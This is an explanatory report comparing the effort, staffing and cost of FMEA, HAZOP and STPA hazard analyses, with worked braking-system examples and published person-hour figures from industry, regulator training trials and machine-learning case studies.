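# The effort, cost and scalability of hazard analysis for complex machine-learning systems

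## What do FMEA, HAZOP and STPA ask people to do, and where does the time go?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it before an accident happens, preferably while the design can still change, and use what they find to alter the design, write safety requirements and plan tests. The work is mostly reading, asking questions and writing down answers, so most of the cost is staff time.

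Three common methods are FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), HAZOP (hazard and operability study) and STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis). FMEA and HAZOP are several decades old, and *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) points out that they come from a time when engineers built systems out of mechanical and electrical parts. STPA is newer, and its developers considered software and human operators from the start. People also use all three to analyse machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

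### A car that brakes for pedestrians

An automatic emergency braking system can illustrate all three methods. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built it as an open demonstrator and run it only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and software calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network trained on labelled images (the detector) searches the camera picture for a pedestrian. A separate check rejects pictures unlike those in the training data. If the detector reports a pedestrian and the picture passes the check, a brake module brakes at full power.

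The team held a hazard workshop with people from all six of its organisations and identified two hazards. The car may fail to detect a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. Failing to detect a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The worked entries below borrow this design. Their details and scores are invented.

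### FMEA: list what can fail

An FMEA starts from the parts of a system, or from the steps of a process, and works upward. The team first draws a block diagram or flowchart, so that everyone has the same system in mind. For each block it lists the failure modes, the particular ways in which that block can fail, then the effect of each on the whole system and its likely causes. Next come scores, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team uses it to decide which rows need action first. One row for the detector might read:

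| Part and function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: mark pedestrians in the camera picture | Marks no one when a pedestrian is there | No braking; the car hits the pedestrian unless the driver brakes | Few training pictures of people pushing bicycles | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 | Add such pictures and test on them separately |

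Filling in the words takes a few minutes, but choosing the scores can take much longer. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives an occurrence scale that runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. Borg and colleagues allow their detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A detector that meets this requirement can still land in the top band for failure if the team counts failures per picture. The rate may be far lower per encounter, because the detector gets another picture a tenth of a second later and may detect the person then. The 4 in the row above assumes encounters. Somebody has to raise the question of which to count, and the team has to settle it before the score is meaningful.

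The detection score is defined in opposite directions in different papers. The medical paper scores lack of detectability, so a high number is bad. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which discusses FMEA alongside STPA for machine learning, describes a scale that rises as detection becomes more likely. Multiplying the scores only makes sense when a high detection score is bad, and a team that mixes the two scales will rank its rows wrongly.

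An FMEA needs someone who knows the method and people who know each part of the system. The medical paper cites strong advice that a team from several professions should do the scoring. For the braking system, that team would include at least a radar engineer, a brake engineer and someone who trained the detector.

### HAZOP: ask how each flow could deviate

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry and examines deviations from what the designers intended. Before any meeting, the leader divides the system into sections and pairs guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" with parameters such as flow, pressure or time. Each sensible pair gives one deviation to discuss. Teikari advises making each section small enough that nothing is missed but large enough to keep the workload bearable, so the size depends largely on the leader's judgement.

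For example, the team might apply the parameter "time" and the guide word "late" to the link from the detector to the brake module, which gives the deviation "detection arrives late". The team then works out the consequences. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay means the car travels about seven metres further before it starts braking. Next, the team looks for causes (a crowded scene slows the detector, or another program takes up the processor) and existing safeguards (the detector must handle at least ten pictures a second). If the safeguards seem inadequate, the team records an action, here to measure the delay under full load. It then moves on to the next pair of parameter and guide word.

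A HAZOP centres on a meeting with fixed roles. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand say the leader should set the scope (which parts of the system, its life cycle and its possible harms the analysis covers), pick the team, plan the study and chair the discussion. They also say the leader should have no responsibility for the system under study. A secretary prepares the worksheets, records what people say and drafts the report. The other members are specialists. The report is a substantial document. The contents list in the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industry in New South Wales, includes the scope, a description of the plant, the team members, the guide words, the main findings and the actions arising.

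Meetings get longer as the number of pairs grows. Teikari cites a Korean project on reactor protection software in which the team asked 20 prepared questions about each of 19 software modules, or 380 questions for a single hazard. At five minutes a question, that would take about 32 hours. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists the same problem among the method's limits, a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail.

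### STPA: ask when a command would be unsafe

An STPA begins with what people want to avoid losing. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out four steps.

The team first names the losses and the hazards that lead to them. In a car example from *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), one loss is death or serious injury, and one hazard is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects. The handbook advises against more than about seven to ten hazards at this level.

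The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands, called control actions in STPA, go down the page and feedback goes up. In the example, the driver sits above the braking controller, which sits above the brakes, and radar and camera supply the feedback. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software that includes machine learning, extends the possible controllers beyond the driver to training, human oversight and government regulation.

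Next the team takes each control action and looks for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for that to happen: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. An unsafe control action for the braking system would be:

*The braking controller does not give the brake command when a pedestrian is on a collision course less than four seconds ahead [hazard: the car does not keep a safe distance].*

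The handbook requires the sentence to name the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. Teams that want full coverage can write a context table, which lists every combination of the conditions under which a command might be given, but the table grows quickly as conditions are added.

The last step is to explain how the unsafe control action could happen. In one loss scenario, a person pushing a bicycle crosses the road. The radar registers an object three seconds ahead and the camera delivers a clear picture, but the training data included almost no people with bicycles, so the detector marks no pedestrian. The controller then records that there is no pedestrian and sends no brake command, and the car hits the person. The team also has to consider cases in which the controller sends the right command but the car doesn't carry it out, for instance because a brake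 valve sticks.

So far, STPA has led to the same problem as the FMEA row, starting from the effect instead of the component failure. The methods differ when no component fails. Suppose the driver is already steering around the pedestrian when the system brakes at full power, and the car skids. The radar, detector and brakes have all done what their designers specified. "Gives the brake command while the driver is steering to avoid the pedestrian" is an ordinary entry in an STPA, but an FMEA that goes from part to part has no obvious row for it.

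STPA also lets the team rule out fewer cases. Borg and colleagues could note that a driver can compensate when the system misses a pedestrian. Leveson and Thomas do not let a team drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard fails too.

Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team of different specialists with a facilitator who knows the method. The facilitator can go through each part of the control structure with the person who understands it, so the whole group does not need to be present throughout.

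### Counting the effort

The usual unit is the person-hour, one person working for one hour. For any of the three methods, the total comes to roughly

*learning the method + gathering information + (meeting hours × people present) + writing up + review + later updates.*

Most of the time spent learning a method falls in the first project. Leveson and Thomas report that professionals can start trying STPA after a few days of training, and that people used to older methods may struggle most because they have things to unlearn. Thomas adds that proficiency takes practice with a qualified instructor.

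According to Leveson and Thomas, most of the time in most industrial STPA projects goes into learning how the system works. About a quarter goes into answering "what if" questions that nobody had considered before, and only a small part into the method itself. They developed and promote STPA, and they present this breakdown as a sign of its efficiency. Any method would require the team to understand the system, so one company may count those hours as hazard analysis and another as ordinary engineering. The second company's total would then be less than half the first's for the same work.

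Writing up a hazard analysis can take longer than the meetings. For a HAZOP of a large process, the US Department of Energy's handbook, DOE (2004), estimates one to four weeks of meetings and two to six weeks of documentation. The meetings can still use more person-time, because only the leader and the scribe do the documentation. For example, three weeks of meetings with six people take 18 person-weeks, while four weeks of writing by two people take eight.

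Review takes calendar time as well as working hours. When Borg and colleagues had reviewers inspect their requirements, each reviewer first read the document alone, and the group met two weeks later to go through all of it. The lead authors then made corrections, and the reviewers checked them.

Here is how the sum might look for a modest, invented HAZOP of the braking system, spread over six weeks:

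| Item | Who, and for how long | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the method | 6 people, 2 hours each | 12 |
| Gathering information and preparing | Leader 20 hours, secretary 10, detector engineer 10 | 40 |
| Meetings | 4 meetings of 3 hours, 6 people | 72 |
| Writing up | Leader and secretary, 20 hours each | 40 |
| Review | 4 readers, 4 hours each | 16 |
| **First study** | | **180** |
| One later update | 4 people, 5 hours each | 20 |

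This team could accurately report that its study took six weeks, twelve hours of meetings or 180 person-hours. The twelve-hour figure is a fifteenth of the real effort. If a reader is told "six people, six weeks" and assumes full-time work at 40 hours a week, they will calculate 1,440 person-hours, eight times the actual figure.

Real studies show the same spread. Leveson and Thomas describe an STPA of a new automated manufacturing process that took a team of eight about 300 person-hours over three weeks. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time, so these meetings took fewer than 48 person-hours. The rest went into one-on-one and small-group discussions and the facilitator's own work.

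### What machine learning adds

A HAZOP team needs a design intention so it can look for deviations, and an FMEA team needs a list of failure modes. For hardware, that list comes from operating experience and the manufacturer. For software, Teikari notes, failure modes are generally unknown, so the team has to rely on experts. A trained detector is harder still to analyse, because nobody wrote down what it should do with each image. Borg and colleagues require 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, but analysts can't work out from that percentage which pedestrians fall in the other 7%. They have to come up with possible cases themselves, such as a person with a bicycle.

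Teams can start from published lists. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) work from five weaknesses of neural networks in driving: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy demand for computing power, opacity, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small disturbances. They derive one hazard from each, including late responses and false obstacles. They also note that two central car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, do not mention neural networks explicitly. A team that follows those standards therefore still has to supply its own list.

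A system may also miss a pedestrian because of how someone collected pictures, labelled them or set up the training months earlier. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats those activities as sections of the system. It gives old guide words new meanings, so "less", which once meant too little water, now means too little data. Of the eleven sections it lists for an underwater robot, only three (the user, the hardware and the data transmission) would appear in an ordinary analysis of the running machine. The other eight concern the model's development or inner workings. The added sections give the team more deviations to discuss and involve new people, such as whoever managed the labelling.

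In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. Their extended version of STPA covers both, along with the layers of the neural network. When they tried it on an emergency braking system, they found unsafe control actions by the developers, such as incompletely defining what the system is rewarded for in training. They rate the extended version's time and cost as "high", compared with "low" for ordinary STPA, but they give no hours to support these judgements.

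Analysts have to decide how far back to go when they set the scope, which is difficult with machine learning. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA and STPA to the development of image generators, notes that a team can divide such a system by component, by development step or by the people involved. Each division requires different information, and the results can differ drastically.

Developers collect new data while a model is in use and train the next version on it. Each new version needs at least a change impact analysis, which identifies the parts of the existing analysis that the change makes invalid. If the braking team retrained its detector every month and each update took the 20 person-hours in the table, a year of updates would take 240 person-hours, more than the original study.

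## How many hours and people have these analyses taken in established engineering fields?

Chemical, medical, nuclear and aviation organisations have carried out hazard analyses for decades, but few have published how many hours the work took. The available figures come from planning estimates, recollections and one timed experiment. They range from about ten person-hours for a student exercise to about 1,500 for a large chemical process. None of these studies set out to examine machine learning, so they give a baseline for judging how much effort it adds.

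### Planning a HAZOP

The DOE handbook gives durations that a manager can use to budget for an analysis before it starts. They come from a 1992 publication by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and cover preparation, team meetings and documentation for a small system and for a large process.

The handbook gives durations in hours, days and weeks. The table below converts them to person-hours for a team of six (a leader, a scribe and four specialists). The conversion assumes eight-hour days and 40-hour weeks, and that all six people attend every meeting but only the leader and scribe do the preparation and documentation.

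| Stage | Small system | Person-hours | Large process | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (2 people) | 8–12 hours | 16–24 | 2–4 days | 32–64 |
| Meetings (6 people) | 1–3 days | 48–144 | 1–4 weeks | 240–960 |
| Documentation (2 people) | 2–6 days | 32–96 | 2–6 weeks | 160–480 |
| **Total** | | **96–264** | | **432–1,504** |

The highest total is about nine months of full-time work for one person. Meetings take at least half the hours in every case, so the total depends heavily on how many people attend. Each extra specialist who attends all of a large study's meetings adds 40 to 160 person-hours. Eight hours of HAZOP a day is a lot to ask of a team. If the team meets for four hours a day over the same number of days, a large study takes 312 to 1,024 person-hours.

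These estimates leave out training, outside review and later updates. The same three stages took 152 person-hours in the invented HAZOP of the emergency braking system, in the middle of the range for a small system. If the team classed the system as large, its estimate would rise about fivefold. CCPS made its estimates for chemical plants more than thirty years ago, so applying them to software is extrapolation.

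DOE describes a similar division of labour for FMEA, in which one person can define the process under study and write up the results but a team has to do the analysis. An FMEA budget therefore also depends heavily on how many people take part in the analysis and for how long.

### What companies and researchers have spent

Makers of medical devices often use FMECA, which is FMEA with an added ranking of how critical each failure is. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) for medical devices* (Onofrio, Piccagli and Segato, 2015) describes how the manufacturer Medtronic applies it to a balloon catheter, a thin tube with an inflatable section that widens blocked arteries. The company requires at least five people: a development engineer, a process engineer, a quality engineer, a clinical specialist and a regulatory specialist.

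The three engineers start by going through the product and how the company makes it. The clinical specialist joins later, and the regulatory specialist joins at the end, when the team reviews the whole analysis. Multiplying the total meeting time by five would therefore overstate the person-hours.

Onofrio and colleagues write that Medtronic spends "a surprising amount of time and resources" on the analysis. They give no hours, but they describe the work that takes up the time. The team searches the company's complaints database, a public US database of device malfunctions, official guidance and the medical literature for failure modes and harms. It scores how often a failure occurs by dividing the number of complaints by the number of similar devices sold, for example over the last three years, and converting the result to a scale from 1 to 10. The members then discuss whether to adjust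 the score. When the researchers tried this themselves, they found that the debate depended strongly on each person's point of view, even when the scores came from data.

Medtronic also has a reason to keep the long version of the analysis. According to Onofrio and colleagues, companies often don't consider faster variants because changing methods could raise questions from auditors and certification bodies. Some of the effort therefore comes from the need to satisfy these bodies, and a more efficient method would not necessarily remove it.

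*A Systems Theoretic Application to Design* (Balgos, 2012), an MIT master's thesis, provides a second medical case, a machine that analyses patients' blood. Its manufacturer had carried out an FMECA throughout the product's development, with people from engineering, science and business. Balgos says such an analysis takes months to years, based on his professional experience and knowledge of the company. He doesn't give the team size or weekly hours, so his figure can't be converted to person-hours.

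University researchers have given somewhat more precise figures for STPA. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) analyses a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. A radar and a camera send data to a collision controller, which signals a brake controller and an engine controller. The analysts identified 14 commands or events that could be unsafe and 22 resulting hazards, 16 of which they rated as catastrophic.

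The first step, finding the unsafe commands, took one week, and the second, working out their causes, took two. Neither step was done full time. According to the paper, two of its four authors did the analysis and the other two reviewed it. Two analysts working full time for three weeks would have spent 240 person-hours, so the actual figure is lower. A later paper by the same group credits the analysis to the first author alone, which would reduce the upper limit to 120 person-hours.

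Both figures cover only part of an STPA. Sulaman and colleagues started with a detailed diagram of the system and stopped before writing safety requirements. The diagram saved them much of the work of learning how the system works, which is usually the largest part of an industrial STPA. They conclude that STPA takes "moderate" effort, which is reasonable for the part they did.

The STPA of a manufacturing process took about 300 person-hours, slightly more than the highest estimate for a small HAZOP. The comparison is rough because nobody applied both methods to the same factory, but it suggests that an industrial STPA can take about as much work as a small HAZOP.

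### Learning the method

Two groups of regulators have tried to find out how much training STPA requires. One was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which wanted its staff to be able to check the STPAs that companies submit when they seek approval for digital control systems. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on a trial with 59 staff members. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

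The NRC held 11 sessions in August and September 2021: four seminars introducing STPA, four workshops for practising it, a forum comparing it with the probability calculations that the agency already uses, and two briefings for managers. In the exercises, participants analysed real control systems without knowing what had gone wrong with them, and found design flaws that the original teams had missed.

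This shows that engineers can learn to take part in an STPA within a few weeks, at least with an expert available to answer questions. Thomas says that the sessions were not a substitute for an 80-hour course, and that participants would need more training to become skilled practitioners or facilitators. Sending a team of six on such a course would take 480 person-hours, more than an entire small HAZOP in the table above. Spread over ten later analyses, the training would add 48 person-hours to each.

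Not everyone on the team needs the full course, so a company could train one facilitator thoroughly and give the other specialists a shorter introduction. Participants in the workshops said access to an expert facilitator was important. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups of two to eight. Every group found real flaws, but groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

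In the NRC trial, experience with older methods was not the obstacle that Leveson and Thomas had warned of. Some of the best performers were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely accidents are. Attendance mattered most, because people who missed a session were confused in the next one and the group had to go back over the material. Participants had joined when their other work allowed, so the trial probably attracted people who were more interested than average. Even so, the main difficulty was finding times when they could all attend.

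The NRC staff wrote that they still needed to work on a real project with an expert's help, and that they had no criteria for judging whether an analyst was competent or an STPA was good enough. When a company adopts a new method, whoever has to approve the results therefore needs training too.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a similar trial by aviation authorities, in which about 20 experts took part in workshops and individual projects. The experts came from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation organisation and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they already knew how such analyses work. About 70 other FAA staff had learned about STPA in three earlier classes.

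This trial did not aim to produce facilitators either. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that the best way to train new ones is to put them on real projects, where they can watch an expert. One participant said that a main insight from the trial was the staffing a good STPA requires.

The same report includes a more optimistic account from BAE, an aerospace company that applied STPA to pilot training. BAE found that people outside the safety profession could understand STPA and that it didn't require the extensive training that other techniques do. Both accounts can be true if BAE meant the people who take part in an analysis and Thomas and Van Houdt meant the people who lead it. In that case, the expensive part of a first project is likely to be the facilitator, whom the company has to hire or spend years training,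 but neither trial gives a figure for this.

### Is STPA cheaper than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has proved "much less costly in terms of time and resources" than traditional methods. They refer to many comparisons with methods such as FMECA, HAZOP and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They give no hours or team sizes for these comparisons, but in a footnote they refer readers to presentations from STPA workshops.

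STPA might plausibly take less time than FMEA because it looks only for what could lead to a hazard, while an FMEA also lists failures that could never hurt anyone. Analysts using STPA can also stop looking for deeper causes once they have found an effective way to prevent the problem. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises this argument by Fleming and colleagues, who compared the two methods for air traffic procedures.

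In the braking system, for example, an FMEA would need a row for a broken status light, but an STPA would include the light only if somebody relied on it for a decision that affected safety.

However, Sulaman and colleagues point out that an FMEA team can keep its list manageable by arranging the system in levels. STPA also includes work that FMEA leaves out, such as looking for accidents that can happen without a component failure. The researchers found it hard to search for causes in their own STPA, partly because there were so many. The time saved on harmless failures probably outweighs this extra work for some systems but not others.

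The blood analyser comparison seems at first to strongly support the claim. The company's FMECA had identified fewer than 70 system-level hazards. Balgos, working alone and in what he calls considerably less time, identified more than 175.

However, Balgos used CAST rather than STPA. CAST is a related method for investigating accidents, and it also relies on a control structure. He applied it after an accident in which the machine had reported a wrong result because foreign material covered a sensor. He therefore knew which part of the machine to look at, while the FMECA team had to consider every part before anything had gone wrong. Balgos argues that the fixed structure of CAST protects against hindsight bias. The structure may help an analyst ask the same questions about each part, but the analyst still knows which parts were involved in the accident.

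Balgos's analysis was also narrower in scope than the FMECA. He examined one hazard and six of almost 20 control loops, while the FMECA also covered electrical safety, infection risks, chemicals, packaging, transport and storage. The FMECA included a relevant fault in how the machine repeats a failed calibration, which Balgos left out because he had assumed that this part of the machine worked. His result shows that one person can find many new hazards by looking closely at a small part of a system, but not how much work a complete analysis would have taken.

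Thomas and Van Houdt list several other favourable reports from aviation. Researchers at Beihang University applied STPA to an experimental remotely piloted aircraft and found it more cost-effective than the standard process. They had little money or experience with the standard methods, which could have made those methods unusually slow for them. Boeing engineers described standard techniques as more complex and costly than STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt give no hours for either case. Most participants in the NRC trial also expected STPA to reduce the effort of reviewing a safety analysis, but the trial did not include a timed review.

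In some cases, engineers applied STPA after other analyses. Rolls-Royce used it on an aircraft engine control system that had already gone through the standard analyses, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The STPA found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. This is good evidence that the second analysis was useful, but it provides little information about relative cost, because the second team could study a finished and documented design. Rolls-Royce also paid for STPA on top of the earlier analyses.

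Sulaman and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having different researchers analyze the collision avoidance system from their earlier study, using the same documents. One had already completed the STPA. The second, who had long experience in industry, carried out an FMEA without looking at the STPA results. Neither had a time limit.

The STPA and FMEA analyses took about the same time, although the researchers only estimated this afterwards and did not publish the hours. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, including 13 that both methods found. A team that used both would have found 30 hazards for roughly twice the effort of using one.

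Each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the person. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years in safety research. The FMEA also included risk scores, which the STPA did not. Both differences could have affected the time taken, and they may have partly offset each other. If STPA had taken much less time, the researchers would probably still have noticed, but they saw no major difference.

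The only comparison with recorded times is a classroom experiment, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The researchers divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven, which analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used all three methods, one per system, in a rotation that applied every method once to every system.

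The students had a one-hour introductory lecture, two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. They wrote down their start and finish times on paper forms. Their task was to produce safety requirements for the software, so the researchers could compare both the time and the output:

| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
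| Person-hours for a group of seven | 10.3 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Minutes for each 1% of requirements | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA, a statistically significant difference. The true gap may be larger, because the STPA groups used almost all of the two hours allowed. The published average, median and spread match sessions of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group probably ran out of time. Two hours of STPA training for a group of seven took another 14 person-hours, slightly more than the analysis itself.

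The last row is more favourable to STPA. STPA took longer than FMEA but produced more requirements, so each requirement took slightly less time (2.6 minutes, compared with 2.9 for FMEA). With only three sessions per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements by type, but the count gives equal weight to trivial and vital ones.

The participants were also beginners, working on well-documented systems with step-by-step instructions. In industry, understanding the system could take much longer than the 22-minute difference between the methods. Experience might also speed up one method more than another. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned a further study with experts in industrial settings.

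Both comparisons that applied STPA and FMEA to the same systems found that STPA took at least as much time. A company planning its first STPA should therefore allow at least as many hours as for an FMEA of the same scope, plus the cost of training or hiring a facilitator.

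## How much effort have analyses of machine-learning and large software systems taken?

Few people who have analysed machine-learning systems have published how long it took. The most specific figure is 10 to 12 hours for one part of a text-to-image system. Google's published figures for STPA on its own software and internal programmes range from about 27 hours to "engineer-weeks". Most of these totals are lower than those for chemical plants and factories, mainly because the analysts covered less and did not count some of the work.

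### Three AI systems and one lead analyst

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems that learn in different ways. The first, from a hospital in the Netherlands, uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second, from researchers in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The third is a text-to-image system that a filmmaker uses to draw storyboards.

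Rismani led all the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. She divided each system into three scopes and drew a control structure for each scope, which made nine diagrams. For the sepsis model, the scopes covered preparing the data, building and testing the model, and using it on the ward. For the insulin device, they covered designing the learning software, running it in the device, and prescribing and supervising the device. For the image system, they covered filtering the training data, combining the image model with safety filters, and the filmmaker's use of the result.

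The diagrams are small. The one for the sepsis data has three controllers: the team that collects the data, the manager of the hospital database and the team that processes the data. One unsafe control action is that the processing team selects measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them would learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion, when its purpose is to warn the doctor earlier. To find this problem, an analyst has to know how hospital records are created but doesn't need to look inside the model. Much of the work in these cases relies on this kind of knowledge, so the time it takes probably depends more on access to the people who have it than on the size of the model.

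The sepsis model was still running in the background for research and doctors weren't using its predictions, so the analysts had to work from simulated use on the ward. They drew two versions of the diagram, one in which doctors may ignore the alarm and one in which they must use it. For simplicity, they left out nurses and parents. A hospital that wanted to use the model would have to add them and find out how they would respond.

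The three cases also involved very different amounts of preparation. For the sepsis case, Rismani held a preliminary meeting with the model's developer and a data scientist, but otherwise relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin case, she met monthly for eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom was developing the dosing software and had worked extensively with doctors. For the image case, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

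Even the insulin figure is uncertain. The main paper describes monthly meetings for eight months, but the supplement describes meetings every two weeks from February to August 2023. Neither states how long the meetings lasted. If three people met for an hour each time, the first schedule gives 24 person-hours and the second about 45.

More preparation did not clearly lead to longer lists of unsafe control actions. The sepsis analyses, which drew on an article and a few conversations, produced 33 across the three scopes. The insulin analysis produced 17 for the device scope, and the supplement gives no totals for the other two scopes. Longer contact with experts may have made the insulin entries more accurate or specific, but Rismani and colleagues did not set out to test this. An analyst who knows little about a system can still write a long list, which someone then has to spend time checking.

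### The 10 to 12 hours, and what came before them

The text-to-image case comes from an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model*. Its lead author carried out an FMEA and an STPA on each of the case's three scopes, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or 60 to 72 hours on all six. Rismani and colleagues repeat the figure in their supplement but give no hours of analysis for the other six of their nine scopes.

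In that time, the FMEA of the training-data scope divided data preparation into six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records, adult images and text that isn't in English. The analyst found 22 failure modes, three to five for each step. In one, the language filter removes new English words or words that only certain social groups use, so the system may be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for.

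The STPA of the same scope had three controllers: a team responsible for ethical and legal requirements, the product team and the automated filters. The analyst examined four of the diagram's six control actions, leaving out the collection of the source data, and listed 22 unsafe control actions. Some repeated the FMEA's findings, including the one about new words. Others concerned how the teams worked together. For example, the ethical and legal team might send its requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters.

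A total of 10 to 12 hours works out to about half an hour for each of these entries. The STPA of the filmmaker's use found only nine unsafe control actions, so the same total works out to more than an hour for each. Because the same range is given for such different tasks, it looks more like an estimate made afterwards than a timed record.

The same range covers both methods, so this study provides no evidence that STPA was faster than FMEA. The comparison is weak because one person did both analyses with the same information, and whichever came second would have benefited from the first.

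The 10 to 12 hours don't include finding out how the system worked. The researchers held hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed the release of text-to-image models. They also ran the workshops with 15 artists, but the descriptions differ. *Beyond the ML Model* mentions three 90-minute workshops, but also a workshop plan with three 90-minute sections. The later paper reports a single workshop. Each artist may therefore have spent 1.5 or 4.5 hours there.

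The following table adds this time to the three STPAs. It assumes that one researcher was present at each interview and workshop session.

| Work | People and time | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 8 interviews of 1 hour, 2 people each | 16 |
| Workshops | 15 artists for 1.5 or 4.5 hours each, 1 researcher for 4.5 hours | 27–72 |
| STPA of three scopes | 1 analyst, 10–12 hours per scope | 30–36 |
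| **Total** | | **73–124** |

On these assumptions, the analysis itself took between a quarter and just under half of the time. The rest went into learning about the system and its users, which fits Leveson and Thomas's account of industrial STPA projects. The share for learning was probably larger than this, because the table leaves out feedback from three co-authors and the time spent recruiting participants, studying what they said and reading published material.

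A company that analysed its own product would save some of this effort because it wouldn't have to recruit developers, although it would still need their time. It might also manage with fewer than 15 artists. The interviews and workshops also supplied information for the three FMEAs, so a project that used both methods would spread that work over six analyses.

The company would have more to do in other ways. Little public information existed about how developers prepare data for these models, so the analyst used a description of the data for Parti, Google's image generator. For the scope that combines several models, the analyst assumed one filter for prompts and one for generated images. A real product can have more filters, and the people who maintain them may disagree about how they work.

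The researchers call their analyses a proof of concept, which matters most for the last step of STPA, the search for loss scenarios. According to the guideline that Rismani and colleagues wrote from their three cases, an analyst can usually find at least two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action fairly easily. The three text-to-image scopes had 47 unsafe control actions in total, so a full list would contain roughly 94 to 235 scenarios. For the filmmaker's use of the system, the analysts linked each action to only one or two. For the insulin device, they wrote an initial list of seven scenarios that applied across many of the 17 actions.

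Grouping scenarios this way is sensible for a first pass, but a team that needs a complete list could spend much longer on this step than the published number of hours.

The lead author had also already learned the methods. *Beyond the ML Model* reports that four of its authors had carried out FMEA and STPA in training programmes or in industry, though none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. A machine-learning engineer new to both methods would need additional time.

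### Google's road closures

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use the method to look for design flaws that could cause outages. Their best-documented analysis concerns a program that marks closed roads on Google Maps. The design they describe uses no machine learning, but they report the hours, the number of people and the results.

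The program receives a list of closed roads from an outside supplier. It compares each new list with the previous one and adds or removes closures on the map. Suppose a new list includes 25th Street, but the program fails to add the closure. The next list still includes 25th Street, so the comparison shows no change and the program never tries again. Google Maps then keeps sending drivers down a closed street. The designers had assumed that the previous list always matched the map.

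Theo Klein, one of the engineers, described the analysis in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast. The developers' colleagues had already approved the design when Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half. In that time the group found about three flaws, and the developers asked for another session. In total, five engineers spent about 27 hours and found seven flaws. Klein and colleagues put the total at 26 hours, as do Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*.

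If all five engineers attended the first session, it took seven and a half person-hours, just over a quarter of the total, and they found nearly half of the flaws in it. The later flaws may have been harder to find, but the total also includes the time the engineers spent fixing all seven. The fixes took little effort because nobody had built the program yet and the team only had to rewrite the design document.

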